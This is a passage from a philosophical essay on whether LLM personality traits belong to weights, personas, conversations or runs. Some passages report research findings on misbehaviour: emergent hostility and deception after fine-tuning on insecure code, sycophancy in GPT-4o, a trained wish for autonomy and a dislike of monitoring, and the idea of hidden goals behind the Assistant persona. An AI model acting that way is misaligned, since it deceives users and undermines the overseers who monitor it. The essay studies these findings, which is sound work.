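His first reason is that a model is an abstract function, which need not exist anywhere in the physical world. As Congdon puts it, weights are just numbers and can't compute anything until hardware runs them. This is a serious problem for a conversation partner, which has to receive and answer messages. But having a trait may not require any activity. Sugar in a sealed jar is soluble even if it never touches water, and weights on a disk could likewise have an expected score of 3.8 before anybody runs them. Sugar is physical, though, unlike a function.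 Someone who thinks this matters can say that the bearer is the weights as they exist on actual machines. There would then be many copies, all with the same trait.

Chalmers also objects that a model doesn't change over time, whereas whatever we talk to changes as the conversation goes on. For a personality trait, this stability is almost an advantage. Psychologists don't expect a person's general level of extraversion to change during a half-hour interview, and an entity that changed with every message would be a poor fit for the idea of a stable trait. The fact that the weights are fixed does create a problem later, when we ask what the trait can cause.

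The remaining reason is that one model behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent description fits it. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman agree. They start from interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. According to Beckmann and Butlin, Goldstein and Lederman find that a model as a whole does not meet this standard. A model in a single conversation does better, because we can predict much of what it will do by assuming that it wants to be helpful, honest and harmless and to pursue whatever goals the prompt gives it. Congdon adds that when a model is told to act as a villain, its apparent beliefs reverse at once.

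A defender of this view can reply that people's behaviour also varies a lot. When Fleeson had people report their behaviour several times a day, the typical person showed nearly every level of every trait within a few weeks. Yet each person's average was very stable from week to week. If a person who is loud at a party and silent at a funeral still has a level of extraversion, then variation across contexts doesn't by itself show that a set of weights lacks one.

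I think this reply is right about variation but overlooks that a funeral happens to a person, while the librarian prompt is closer to a script. When an outgoing actor plays a shy librarian, we don't count her lines when estimating her extraversion, and someone who attributes the trait to the weights might want to exclude the librarian prompt for the same reason. But the model speaks as the Assistant in most of the remaining prompts, so the resulting average looks more like a fact about the Assistant than about the weights, which produce the librarian just as readily.

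### What the trait can cause if the weights never change

Suppose that each set of weights is a separate bearer of the trait. If 90 per cent of prompts are default prompts, model A's average is 3.59, and it will stay at 3.59 for as long as those weights exist. Because the trait is constant, it can't explain why model A scored 3.8 on one test and 1.7 on another, which is explained by the change of prompt. The trait could at most be a between-entity cause, helping to explain why model A tends to score higher than model B.

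This view also makes it hard to understand how model A could have been less extraverted. A person could have been shyer and still have been the same person, but a set of weights is a particular list of numbers, so changing any of the numbers would make it a different set.

Even the between-entity claim needs more than the two definitions provide. An average can't cause the scores it averages, and a pattern of responses can't cause those responses. Anyone who accepts the causal definition of validity therefore has to identify the trait with whatever in the weights produces the high average, and this might differ between models. One model could score high because its developers rewarded cheerful replies, and another because it learned from a lot of fiction with talkative narrators. The two models would have equal scores without sharing any internal feature that could properly be called "extraversion".

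### Fine-tuning as a change in one continuing bearer

In ordinary speech, a model can change. Lambert recounts that an April 2025 update made GPT-4o so flattering that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. We naturally say that GPT-4o became sycophantic and then recovered, even though the update replaced one set of weights with another. In this sense, the bearer of the trait is a series of weights, $w_0, w_1, w_2$ and so on, and its trait $T_D(w_t)$ can rise and fall over time. A within-entity cause is then possible, because a change in GPT-4o could change its own scores.

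Someone who takes this route must say what continues from one set of weights to the next. The name is not enough, since a company can give any name to any model. Congdon also points out that GPT-5 sends different messages to different internal models. Users don't equate the model with the product either. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, users protested so intensely that it brought GPT-4o back for paying users within about a day. The protesters evidently thought they had lost one model and received another.

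Most of what a model has learned carries over during fine-tuning. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers, which a developer can later remove. Habits can survive as well. Lambert shows several fine-tuned versions of one Llama model answering a question about where to buy steroids. The sarcastic version jokes about Arnold Schwarzenegger and the poetic one talks about rivers carving stone, but all of them decline to help, as the original did.

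Beckmann and Butlin describe a more dramatic case, in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The resulting model gave hostile or deceptive answers to half of a set of unrelated questions, while versions trained on secure code gave none. Beckmann and Butlin argue that training on insecure code could hardly have taught the model to give bad medical advice or write sinister dinner invitations, so the capacity for these must already have been in the weights. If so, much of what was in the weights persisted even though the model's apparent character changed almost completely.

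However, this kind of continuity can branch. Maiya and colleagues could turn one starting model into two coexisting versions, one kindly and humorous and the other malevolent. If both are the original model, then one bearer is kindly and malevolent at the same time. If neither is, fine-tuning creates new bearers after all. One could say that the branches are separate bearers with a shared past, but that is a decision about how to count bearers, which test scores can't settle.

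Branching does have one advantage for research. Researchers can routinely fine-tune one copy of a model's weights and leave another unchanged, whereas they can't both give a person a drug and withhold it from that person at the same time. The difference between the two copies' scores is good evidence of what the fine-tuning did, whether we count the copies as one bearer of the trait or two.

### What fine-tuning does to the scores

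Zierahn and colleagues compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions of the same models that developers had trained to follow instructions. The further training moved Big Five scores towards socially desirable traits. If each set of weights is a separate bearer of the trait, the tuned models are different respondents from the base models. If the same bearer persists through training, its character may have improved, or it may only be giving more flattering answers, as people do once they learn what an interviewer approves of.

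Some of the shift in scores between the base and tuned models could also come from a change in which character answers, even if no character has become nicer. Anthropic likens a base model to an author, who has to keep track of the beliefs and intentions of many characters. Given a questionnaire, a base model may answer as any respondent who could plausibly appear in such a text, while the tuned model usually answers as the Assistant.

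Fine-tuning can also affect how much the answers vary. Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, fine-tuned models on about 2,100 personal essays, each labelled high or low on the writer's Big Five traits. They then gave the models a Big Five questionnaire, with prompts that told them which traits to show. The spread of answers was about 15 to 33 per cent smaller after fine-tuning in all four models for which the study lists it. With numerical answers, for example, the figure for GPT-3.5 fell from 1.80 to 1.23. The study calls these figures standard deviations in one place and variances in another. If they are variances, the standard deviations fell by only about 8 to 18 per cent.

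Rajput and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning makes models more reliable subjects for personality tests. But they calculated the spread over the 32 profiles, and a model that follows its instructions should answer differently when the prompt asks for a different profile. A smaller spread could mean that the model had become steadier, or that it was responding less to the profile. The accuracy results give some support to the second explanation. No version reproduced all five requested traits for more than 3 of the 32 profiles, where guessing would get 1, and the only version to reach 3 was Gemma 7B before any of this fine-tuning.

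The two definitions of a weights-level trait can lead to different conclusions about whether fine-tuning changed it. For example, a model might score 2 when prompted to act as an introvert and 4 when prompted to act as an extravert, then 2.5 and 3.5 after fine-tuning. With equal numbers of both prompts, the average is 3 before and after, so the trait as an average is unchanged, but the trait as a pattern has changed because the model now responds less to the prompt.

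The narrower spread also fits either view of the bearer. Fine-tuning may have replaced a variable respondent with a less variable one, or made one respondent less variable. The second description would support a within-entity cause only if fine-tuning changed the scores by changing the trait. It may have changed them another way, because in some versions the researchers included about half of the questionnaire in the training material, with answers constructed to fit each profile, and a model can learn from this how to answer the questionnaire. The "before" models are also an imperfect baseline, since GPT-3.5 was already a trained chatbot. The researchers trained each version only once, so the size of the effect might differ if they repeated the training.

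Lambert describes a test of how character training changes a model's preferences among traits. The model had to choose silently between two traits and answer in the style of one, and another model judged which it had chosen. The researchers used 25,000 such answers to rank about 150 traits by how strongly the model favoured them. After character training, the preferences were stronger, and models that had started from different weights ended up with similar ones. On the weights view, each set of weights has its own traits, and the sets came to resemble each other, as two people might. But the researchers had trained all the models towards the same written character, so it is at least as natural to say that the models had learned to play the same part.

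Beckmann and Butlin point out that the two descriptions would merge if training ever made every persona except the Assistant inaccessible. The weights could then produce only one character, so it would hardly matter whether we attributed the trait to the weights or to that character. The choice matters as long as a sentence in the prompt about a shy librarian can still change the score.

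## The view that a persona has the trait

If a persona has the trait, the librarian's score of 1.7 is unsurprising, because the prompt introduced a different respondent and a shy librarian should score lower than the Assistant. This view also matches how people talk about chatbots, since users get to know a character with a manner and values, and few of them think about weights. But researchers use the word "persona" in at least three senses, and the librarian's score belongs to a different thing under each.

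### Three things called a persona

A persona can be a role described in a prompt, such as the shy librarian or any of the 406 characters that Llama 3.3 70B played. The description may be one line long, and the role lasts only as long as the prompt. If roles have traits, the librarian and the Assistant are separate entities, each with its own level of extraversion.

"Persona" can also mean the trained Assistant, which appears without anyone describing it. If only the Assistant has traits, its extraversion is about 3.75, and the score of 1.7 shows only how the Assistant portrays a librarian.

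A persona can also be a stable region in a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Beckmann and Butlin propose that activations tend to settle into a few such regions, each with its own coherent character. The trait then belongs to whichever region is active, and the wording of the prompt doesn't determine which one that is. Librarians are close to the Assistant on the map of roles they discuss, so all three scores may come from one persona, which scored 1.7 when it played a quiet librarian.

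### From role-play to persona selection

The persona view began as a way to talk about chatbots without attributing minds to language models. In 2022 a writer using the name Janus described a text-prediction model as a simulator that can generate a huge range of characters. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) applied a similar idea to chatbots in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. Berger and Dung (2026) explain it with a play in *Mask or Mind?*, their survey of such views. We can say that Hamlet killed Polonius because he mistook him for Claudius, and nobody will think the actor made that mistake. Similarly, we can describe a chatbot's character in psychological terms without applying those terms to the model.

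In this account, many characters fit the opening of a conversation, and each new word narrows the range, much as a part takes shape in an improvised play. A questionnaire given in a single conversation would help create the character it describes, since an early answer of 5 to "I am the life of the party" rules out most reclusive characters. A human improviser also has a personality offstage, but Shanahan and colleagues describe the chatbot as role-play "all the way down", with no such personality underneath.

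On the simulator view, the Assistant is one character among many. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a language model learns to simulate people, fictional characters and AI systems because it can't predict text about them well otherwise. They argue that later training gives the Assistant a special place among these characters by selecting and refining it, and that its traits then largely determine what the chatbot does.

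The theory predicts that training a model on a reply will make the Assistant more like a character who would give that reply. This would explain why GPT-4o became hostile in unrelated conversations after training on insecure code, since a person who secretly puts security holes in other people's programs is probably not a decent helper. Better evidence is that the general hostility did not appear when researchers kept the insecure code but rewrote the users' messages to ask for it. If training only strengthened the habit of writing such code, the new wording should have made little difference. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

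A description can change the character even without examples. Researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German, although the training had included no German replies.

The Assistant also seems to have inherited some habits from human characters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained sugar cravings by referring to "our ancestors" and "our bodies", and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Features in the network that are active on people's sarcastic writing can also make the Assistant sarcastic. Marks and colleagues caution that the evidence from features may be one-sided, because features from earlier training may be easier to interpret than new ones.

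### Whether anything besides the persona affects the answers

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant accounts for everything a chatbot does. Some people picture the model as a shoggoth, an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and has goals of its own. It could change what the Assistant says or does to serve those goals. Others think of the model as an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. An intermediate view is that the model might contain a simple mechanism, a "router", that selects which persona to use.

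Personality tests would be especially hard to interpret if a model had a router that switched between characters. Marks and colleagues imagine developers who train a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a character who lies about it, or it could learn to switch, whenever the subject comes up, to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who therefore isn't lying. A model could likewise answer questionnaire items about parties as one character and items about work as another, and the overall profile would describe neither character.

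The evidence they discuss is mixed. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file. This counts against a strong version of the shoggoth picture, because an agent with its own goals should still have them when the Assistant is absent. Another result suggests that the Assistant's preferences also affect what the model writes in the user's turn. In this test, a user's message said that the user would pose a probability puzzle if a coin landed heads and ask for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed it with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. In many versions of this test, the same model before its chat training usually gave the two about equal odds.

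Marks and colleagues think several of these pictures could explain the coin result. One possibility is that the Assistant's traits affect everything the model writes. If so, the librarian's score of 1.7 may partly reflect the Assistant's traits, and the same prompt might produce a different librarian in a model with a livelier Assistant.

### Characters as real patterns

Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that characters such as the Assistant exist and plausibly have minds. This goes further than accepting the persona selection model as a useful way of predicting chatbots. They rely on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that a pattern is real if it allows a more efficient description than a list of every detail. In the Game of Life, a computer simulation on a grid, a shape called a glider travels across the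 squares, and anyone can predict where it will go without calculating what happens to each square. Similarly, nobody can predict a chatbot's reply by working through its activations by hand, but it is easy to guess that an Assistant will apologise if a user tells it off for being condescending. On Dennett's view, which is a form of interpretationism, this predictive success is enough for the Assistant to have mental states.

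Keeling and Street contrast chatbot characters with Wilson, the volleyball that Chuck befriends on a desert island in the film *Cast Away*. If Chuck's brother joined him and the two men separately predicted how Wilson would react, nothing about the ball would make their predictions agree. But two users who disagree about how a chatbot character would respond can ask it and see who was right. Similarly, if two researchers estimate a character's extraversion from separate samples of its behaviour and keep getting very different results, the character probably has no particular level of extraversion.

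Keeling and Street use the game Dungeons & Dragons to show that being predictable isn't enough for a character to have a mind. Roberta plays a Ruthless Queen and Callum plays a bard. Callum can predict the Queen's next move from her desire for order at court, but he can predict it just as well from Roberta's desire for an enjoyable game and her ideas about how the Queen behaves. The second method still works when Roberta steps out of character. The two players' minds explain everything, so there is no need to assume that the Queen has one too. Keeling and Street think a chatbot character is different because the model behind it has no coherent psychology and so can't take Roberta's place in the explanation.

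This argument is a reasonable defence of the Assistant but a much weaker one of the librarian. The Assistant follows instructions and has plenty of information about librarians, so it can fill Roberta's role when the prompt asks for a librarian. By the same reasoning that denies the Queen a mind, we should attribute the librarian's behaviour to the Assistant whenever doing so predicts that behaviour equally well. The argument also places characters in the exchange between a user and one or more models. This can explain how the Assistant persists through a change of model mid-conversation, but not why the Assistant in two separate conversations would be the same bearer.

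### A map of 275 roles

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for personas inside three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B). They had each model play 275 roles, including an analyst, a bohemian and a ghost. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under each of five prompts, giving 1,200 responses. Another language model classified each response as playing the role fully, partly or not at all. The researchers then averaged the activations separately for full and partial performances of each role. Each average was a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and each model had between 377 and 463 points.

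Principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points is most spread out, showed that the roles differed in relatively few ways. Explaining 70 per cent of the variance among the points took four components in Gemma, eight in Qwen and 19 in Llama. Averaging over hundreds of responses removes much of the variation between them, so this result doesn't show that four numbers describe most of what Gemma is doing when it plays a role. In ordinary chatbot replies, the components of persona space explained only 19 to 34 per cent of the variance in activations. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and grammar of the replies.

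The first component was almost the same in all three models, with the roles' positions correlating above .92 between models. Evaluators and consultants were at one end, and ghosts and bards were at the other. The default Assistant was only 3 per cent of the range from the consultants' end, but it was much closer to the middle on the next nine components. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an Assistant axis as the direction from the average of all fully played roles to the default Assistant. A position on this axis measures how much the current character resembles the Assistant.

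The researchers could also examine Gemma before its chat training, and the main components were nearly identical to those after it. This fits the claim by Marks and colleagues that training selects the Assistant from a range of characters the model could already simulate.

The Assistant axis doesn't correspond to any one of the Big Five. When Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits instead of roles, the Assistant's end of the main component included "conscientious", "methodical" and "calm", and the other end included "flippant", "mercurial" and "bitter". A questionnaire would divide these among conscientiousness, neuroticism and agreeableness. Two characters could therefore be far apart on the axis and have the same extraversion score, or be close together and have different scores, as with the Assistant and the shy librarian.

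### Shallow roles and deeper personas

Even if a few dimensions are enough to describe the differences between personas, the personas may shade into one another without clear boundaries. Beckmann and Butlin look for regions that a model tends to enter and does not easily leave. They find partial evidence for three: the Assistant, the "evil" character that emerged from training on insecure code, and "Aura", Chalmers's name for the apparently conscious companion that some users report after long conversations. Researchers who trained models on bad medical advice and on advice about extreme sports found that both changed the activations in much the same direction, as would be expected if both produced the same evil character. In another study, training on only 600 short answers in which a model claimed to be conscious also produced a desire for autonomy and a dislike of monitoring.

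Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" only for a stable profile to which a model can return. Most characters in prompts are roles, which leave the model's persona much as it was. For example, a model can play Charles Darwin without having a Darwin persona. They cite *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), which found that convincing historical roles left a model's internal representations of what is true largely intact, while training that produced an evil character changed them more broadly. Voldemort can be either a role or a persona. An Assistant playing Voldemort refuses harmful requests, whereas a model that researchers have pushed further into the character does not. Both might give the same answers to a questionnaire, but the answers would belong to the Assistant in the first case and to the evil persona in the second.

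Other studies find that the Assistant differs from prompted roles. Chat training makes models more certain about what comes next, and *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that this effect was concentrated in the Assistant's own text and stronger for the default Assistant than for characters in system prompts. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) had models play a pirate, a dragon and other characters and judge which texts each character would claim as its own. To predict the judgements of such distinctive characters, the researchers had to measure how surprising a text was for the character relative to how surprising it was for the Assistant.

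The border between roles and personas may be gradual. *Many Are My Names* (2026) describes two internal features that move a model between speaking as a character and speaking as an Assistant who is portraying one. One feature was active in 4.3 per cent of the Assistant's text and at least 97.5 per cent of the text for three characters. For a fourth character, Jane, whose style was closest to the Assistant's, it was active in 45 per cent. A model playing a character like Jane might answer part of a questionnaire as Jane and part as the Assistant portraying her, and its ratings from 1 to 5 wouldn't show where it switched.

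### The same persona in many conversations

On Beckmann and Butlin's model-persona view, a mind is the set of mechanisms in a model that produce its behaviour when a particular persona region is active. The Assistant is therefore a single mind even across a thousand simultaneous conversations with one model. Beckmann and Butlin imagine a user who grows attached to a character called Aura, loses the account and coaxes the same model into playing Aura again. It seems natural to say that the user has found Aura again, at least to some extent. They also mention the television series *Pantheon*, in which an engineer's captors run several copies of his uploaded mind at once and erase their memories every day. The copies share his skills and temperament, and we recognise all of them as him.

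There is some evidence that a persona's preferences have a basis in the model's mechanisms. Beckmann and Butlin describe a direction in the activations that indicates how much the model likes a task. When the Assistant is active, the signal is strong for creative writing and weak for writing a phishing email, but it becomes strong for phishing when an evil persona is active. If extraversion worked the same way, each persona could have its own level on a single internal scale.

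One drawback of this view is that separate conversations share no memories. One user could convince Aura that something happened while another convinced it of the opposite, and if Aura were a single mind, it would then believe both. This is less of a problem for attributing a trait to a persona than for attributing a mind to it. A person can be extraverted without remembering a particular event, and a persona can be equally extraverted in two conversations where its beliefs conflict. The view also gives retesting its usual meaning, because repeating a questionnaire in 30 fresh conversations, as Contreras did, would test one respondent 30 times.

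This view depends on whether the regions have real borders. The map of roles comes from one study of three fairly small open models, and Beckmann and Butlin call the evidence partial. They concede that without borders, the simulator view would fit better and there would be no persona to find again in the next conversation.

### When the prompt names the trait

Suppose a system prompt says "you are very extraverted" and the model then scores 4.9. Someone who thinks that personas have traits can say that the prompt created an extraverted character and the questionnaire measured its extraversion. A sceptic will say that the model followed an instruction. A shy student could also score 4.9 if a psychologist asked her to answer as an extravert would, and her score would only show that she knew what extraverts are like. Experimenters call such a result a manipulation check, because it confirms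 that the instruction changed the answers as intended.

The sceptic could compare a language model's test to a questionnaire that somebody fills in for Hamlet. Most readers would give him a high score for neuroticism, and they would broadly agree because they had read the same play. But Hamlet's gloom can't cause their answers. Readers form a view of Hamlet from Shakespeare's words and answer according to that view, so the score measures how they understand the play.

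Keeling and Street deny that the characters in chatbot conversations are just another kind of fictional character. A model playing Hamlet can answer questions that Shakespeare never considered, which the Hamlet on the page cannot do. But the Ruthless Queen can also answer new questions, because Roberta answers them for her.

A model instructed to play a persona might agree with "I start conversations" only because the statement means nearly the same as the instruction. If the persona also told long stories, suggested group outings and kept a dull chat going, the score would have predicted behaviour that the instruction never mentioned. That would rule out mere word-matching, but a good actor would do these things too. Berger and Dung call this the problem of similarity. The better a system is at role-play, the more its behaviour, and possibly its internal representations, resembles a real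 agent's.

A company that plans to use the same prompt with its customers may not care whether the extraversion is an act. The causal definition of validity is stricter, and here the instruction seems to explain the answers without any extraversion. The best reply is that the instruction may work by changing an internal state. Marks and colleagues report that prompts and fine-tuning can change a character through the same persona vectors, which are directions in the activations that track a trait and let researchers alter it. If extraversion has such a direction, the prompt might push the model along it, which could cause both the high score and the long stories. The questionnaire would then measure a real state, even though somebody had produced it deliberately, just as a thermometer measures the real temperature of a room that somebody has just heated. Researchers have to change the state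 directly to find out whether this happens.

### Pretending to be a character and realising it

Chalmers has a different reply to the charge of pretence. As Berger and Dung report his view, a model may role-play a character or realise it, depending on how persistent the behaviour is. An actor stops behaving like Hamlet when the play ends. If a model never dropped its character and always did what that character would do, saying that it was only pretending would add nothing. The model would have the character's beliefs and desires, or at least what Chalmers calls quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires.

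A system has a quasi-belief if its behaviour makes sense on the assumption that it has the belief. In a passage that Congdon quotes, Chalmers admits that such states are "cheap", since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map can have them. Quasi-extraversion would be just as easy to have, because any system that reliably behaved like an extravert would have it. Attributing it to a system would only describe the system's behaviour, and the causal definition still requires something that produces the behaviour and the test answers.

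Chalmers's reply best supports attributing the trait to the Assistant, because developers train it to appear by default and to stay in character. It gives little support for attributing the trait to the librarian, which one line of text created and another can remove. It supports the case for a persona region only to the extent that the region is hard to leave. But Lu and colleagues found that conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, or about the model's own workings, often moved the activations away from even the Assistant, and concluded that training ties models to it only loosely. Berger and Dung note that nobody has established how persistent a character must be to count as realised.

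The forum post *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* gives another reason to treat the Assistant differently. A model playing John F. Kennedy can't sign a cheque or walk across a room as the real Kennedy could, and it could probably work out that it isn't Kennedy just from the number of languages it understands. The Assistant's claim to be an AI that answers questions would pass this kind of check, but many of its questionnaire answers would not. Chatbots usually wait for the user to write first, so an Assistant that strongly agrees with "I start conversations" is saying something false about itself, like the Claude model that said it was wearing a blazer. The Assistant might still have a lively manner that the questionnaire detects, but the items can't be measuring it the way they do in people, who answer by thinking about conversations they have started.

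### What a persona's trait would have to cause

To test whether extraversion causes differences in scores between personas, researchers need many personas, and the 406 characters that Llama 3.3 70B played would be enough. They also need evidence from outside the questionnaire of how outgoing each character is. A prompt that says "very extraverted" can't provide it because the prompt tells the model how to answer. A prompt that only says "Hamlet" is better, but the score may then show only what the model has learned about Hamlet. If the trained Assistant has the trait, each model supplies one respondent, and comparing Assistants also means comparing sets of weights. If persona regions have the trait, a model may contain only three, which is far too few for a factor analysis.

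A within-entity cause requires a persona to remain the same persona while its extraversion changes. This is hardest to understand for a prompted role. If a researcher replaces "shy librarian" with "outgoing librarian", the two characters share only the word "librarian". The Assistant is an easier case. Developers could make it livelier without changing its name or values, and most users would say that the same character had changed.

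Persona regions also allow for change, since Beckmann and Butlin compare small movements within a region to moods. But if a persona is only a profile of traits, one that became less extraverted would be a different persona. For a persona's extraversion to change, something else has to identify the persona, and its values are a natural choice. The Assistant and the shy librarian could then be one persona, provided that both still refuse to help poison a reservoir. To show that extraversion caused this persona's score to fall from 3.8 to 1.7, researchers would have to change its extraversion without changing its values. That may be difficult, because several of the known persona vectors shift together during fine-tuning.

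## The view that a single conversation or run has the trait

Two people are using the same chatbot. One has been trading jokes with it for an hour, and its replies have become playful. The other has asked for help with a tax form. If each now pasted in an extraversion questionnaire, the scores might well differ, even though the weights, the system prompt and the Assistant persona are the same. Only the conversations differ, so perhaps each conversation has its own level of extraversion.

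### A questionnaire with a change of model halfway

Suppose a researcher presents a 50-item questionnaire, one item at a time, in a single conversation. After item 25, the service switches from a standard model to a reasoning model, which receives the transcript so far and answers the rest. The answers to the five extraversion items before the switch average 4.2, and the answers to the five after it average 3.0.

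If the thread has the trait, one respondent scored 3.6. If virtual instances have it, two respondents each answered half the questionnaire, and 3.6 describes neither of them. The researcher might then go back to item 41 and have the reasoning model regenerate the last ten answers. This adds a run but arguably not a virtual instance. Anyone who attributes traits to runs would have to count a new respondent, even if all ten answers came out the same.

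### Chalmers's case for threads

Chalmers argues that we talk to virtual entities tied to the memory of a conversation. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he wants an entity that really takes part in the exchange and lasts as long as the conversation does. It should also form a single system, with coherent apparent beliefs and desires that match those we attribute to it. A virtual instance doesn't last long enough, because it ends whenever the service switches models, which can happen without the user noticing.

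In a passage that Congdon quotes, Chalmers says the steps are connected because each instance receives the conversation's history from the one before. He calls this roughly a memory relation, and a thread is a series of instances connected in this way. He favours a similar account of people, on which memories and other psychological connections make someone the same person over time. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* reports that he compares a thread to an online shopping cart. Different machines around the world may run the cart at different times, but it keeps its contents and customers can add to it, so we have no reason to call it unreal.

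Congdon thinks threads are less solid than this. In principle, a service could alternate between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet at every token, and he expects the text would still be coherent. It is hard to say what single interlocutor would have written it. He concludes that if threads exist at all, each lasts about one token. He also mentions mixture-of-experts models, which send different tokens through different parts of the network. These are a weaker example because, as Beckmann and Butlin point out, all tokens in such a model share the same attention layers, which carry information from earlier text.

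The alternating pair is less of a problem for someone who only wants to attribute a test score. If the pair reliably scored about 3.6, we could say the combination had a stable tendency, as a choir has a characteristic sound. A thread with one unplanned switch at item 25 has no such stability.

### Birch's objection and the stored attention states

The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that anything persists through a conversation in the way users imagine. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* quotes him as saying that each step is a separate processing event, which may take place in a different data centre from the one before. He compares the chatbot to a medical practice where patients see a different doctor each time. Even if each doctor left a full transcript for the next, they would still be different doctors. Birch adds that random sampling further weakens the connection between steps,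 because the model's internal state at one step leaves much of its next state undetermined.

The forum post replies that a random choice need not break continuity. Someone could list five things to do, give each a probability, and commit to whichever one a random draw selected. If it selected a walk, the person who went for the walk would still be the person who wrote the list. The post also argues that the doctors are a poor comparison, since they have different brains and know many things not in the notes. Two steps of a conversation with one model use the same weights, and the model has only the text to work from.

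Beckmann and Butlin make a more technical reply. As a model processes a token, each of its attention heads computes a key, which indicates what sort of information the token's position offers, and a value, which contains that information. The software stores both. At a later token, the head computes a query, compares it with the stored keys, and retrieves the values in proportion to how well their keys match. In Llama 3 70B, predicting the token after the 101st draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 of these connections to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers.

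Some of this information isn't in the transcript. When Claude had to write a line that rhymed with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a feature for "rabbit" became active before the first word of the new line and influenced the words leading up to "rabbit" at the end. Beckmann and Butlin think the feature works much like an intention. They also use the example to argue against threads. If another model takes over the conversation, it can't use the stored keys and values, so it must compute its own from the transcript. If the switch came after the words "His hunger", the new model might plan to end on "habit" instead. In their view, the conversation would then contain two minds, one after the other.

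When a conversation moves to another server running the same model, the new server usually has to process the transcript again, but it arrives at almost exactly the same internal states. I think this partly supports Birch, because only the text has to pass between servers. But the text restores much more than a doctor's notes would, including plans that nobody wrote down. This also matters for personality tests, because two runs of the same model with the same text so far are in practically the same state, so a run can't have a hidden mood that its text and weights don't determine.

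A switch of model might not show up in the scores. The reasoning model could read the first 25 answers and continue in the same style, so that all 50 form a consistent profile. Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, warns against concluding from a recognisable character that the same entity is still there. A listener may recognise David Gilmour's style in an unfamiliar guitar solo that turns out to be by an expert imitator. Similarly, consistent answers are evidence of a consistent character, but two virtual instances can have the same character.

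### One persona within one conversation

Beckmann and Butlin also consider dividing conversations where the persona changes. On their instance-persona view, a mind is the part of a virtual instance in which a single persona region is active. A conversation that drifts from the Assistant to Aura would contain two minds even if the model never changed. Defenders of this view don't have to explain how separate conversations could share a mind without sharing memories, as they would if they held that Aura is the same mind wherever it appears. Each part also has fairly coherent values, which a whole virtual instance may lack.

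The difficulty is that Aura would begin with access to the Assistant's earlier states, since the stored keys and values cover the whole conversation. Beckmann and Butlin compare this with Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his brain. His acquaintances said he was no longer Gage, but we usually think the same man survived with a different character, and he kept his memories. A supporter of the instance-persona view can reply that we count Gage as one man largely because he had one body, and that character may matter more for a conversation, which has no body. But Aura would still share the Assistant's memories, and Beckmann and Butlin accept that this counts against the view.

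Another problem is that the persona region seems to be active only while the model is writing. In a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B, researchers held the model near the Assistant while it wrote its replies in a conversation that would otherwise have drifted towards Aura. This barely changed the model's position on the Assistant axis while it was processing the user's messages. One could accept that the persona exists intermittently, or say that it persists because the model is ready to return to it. The second answer has some support, because editing the stored states from earlier replies changed which persona came back.

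In a questionnaire, the user writes nearly all the text, and the model may write only a single digit per turn. If the persona changed at item 30, the new persona would answer with the old persona's 29 ratings in its context. Its score could depend heavily on those ratings, so even if we knew exactly where the persona changed, we would not know whose extraversion the later answers reflect.

### Retesting by resampling

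Lord and Novick defined a person's true score as an average over repeated measurements. *Understanding Measurement Precision from a Regression Perspective* (2024) adapts their definition as

$\tau = E(S \mid \eta)$

where $S$ is the observed score and $\eta$ is the person's position on the latent variables. The average is over independent measurements of the same individual at the same position. With people this is only a thought experiment, because they remember the last test. With a language model, a researcher can come close to doing it by opening a new conversation with the same prompt. The weights are the same and the earlier answers are gone.

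*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) uses this procedure, with 100 independent runs of each scale per model. It treats the mean as the level of the model's trait and the variance as a sign of the trait's stability, to be compared with people's test-retest reliability. In Contreras's study, scores from different sets of runs correlated at .965 or more. Contreras calls repeated runs fundamentally different from human retesting, where memory and mood affect the second result.

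The average over many runs approaches $E[S \mid w, c]$, the expected score for those weights and that prompt, not for any particular run. If 100 runs average 3.75 and one of them scored 3.2, then 3.75 is not that run's long-run average, because that run happened only once. Similarly, if someone tosses a fair coin ten times and gets seven heads, the probability of one half is a property of the coin and the way it is tossed, not of those ten tosses. In the terms Holland used for human test-takers, the "stochastic subject" here is the weights together with the prompt.

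Individual answers can vary considerably while averages stay stable. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), each model received three items twice with identical prompts. The two answers matched in 70.5 per cent of cases and correlated at .55. For 35 other items that appeared in more than one questionnaire, the 50 models' average answers correlated at .915 between the two appearances. The comparison is rough because the items differ, but the results are what we would expect if each answer were a noisy sample from a fairly stable source.

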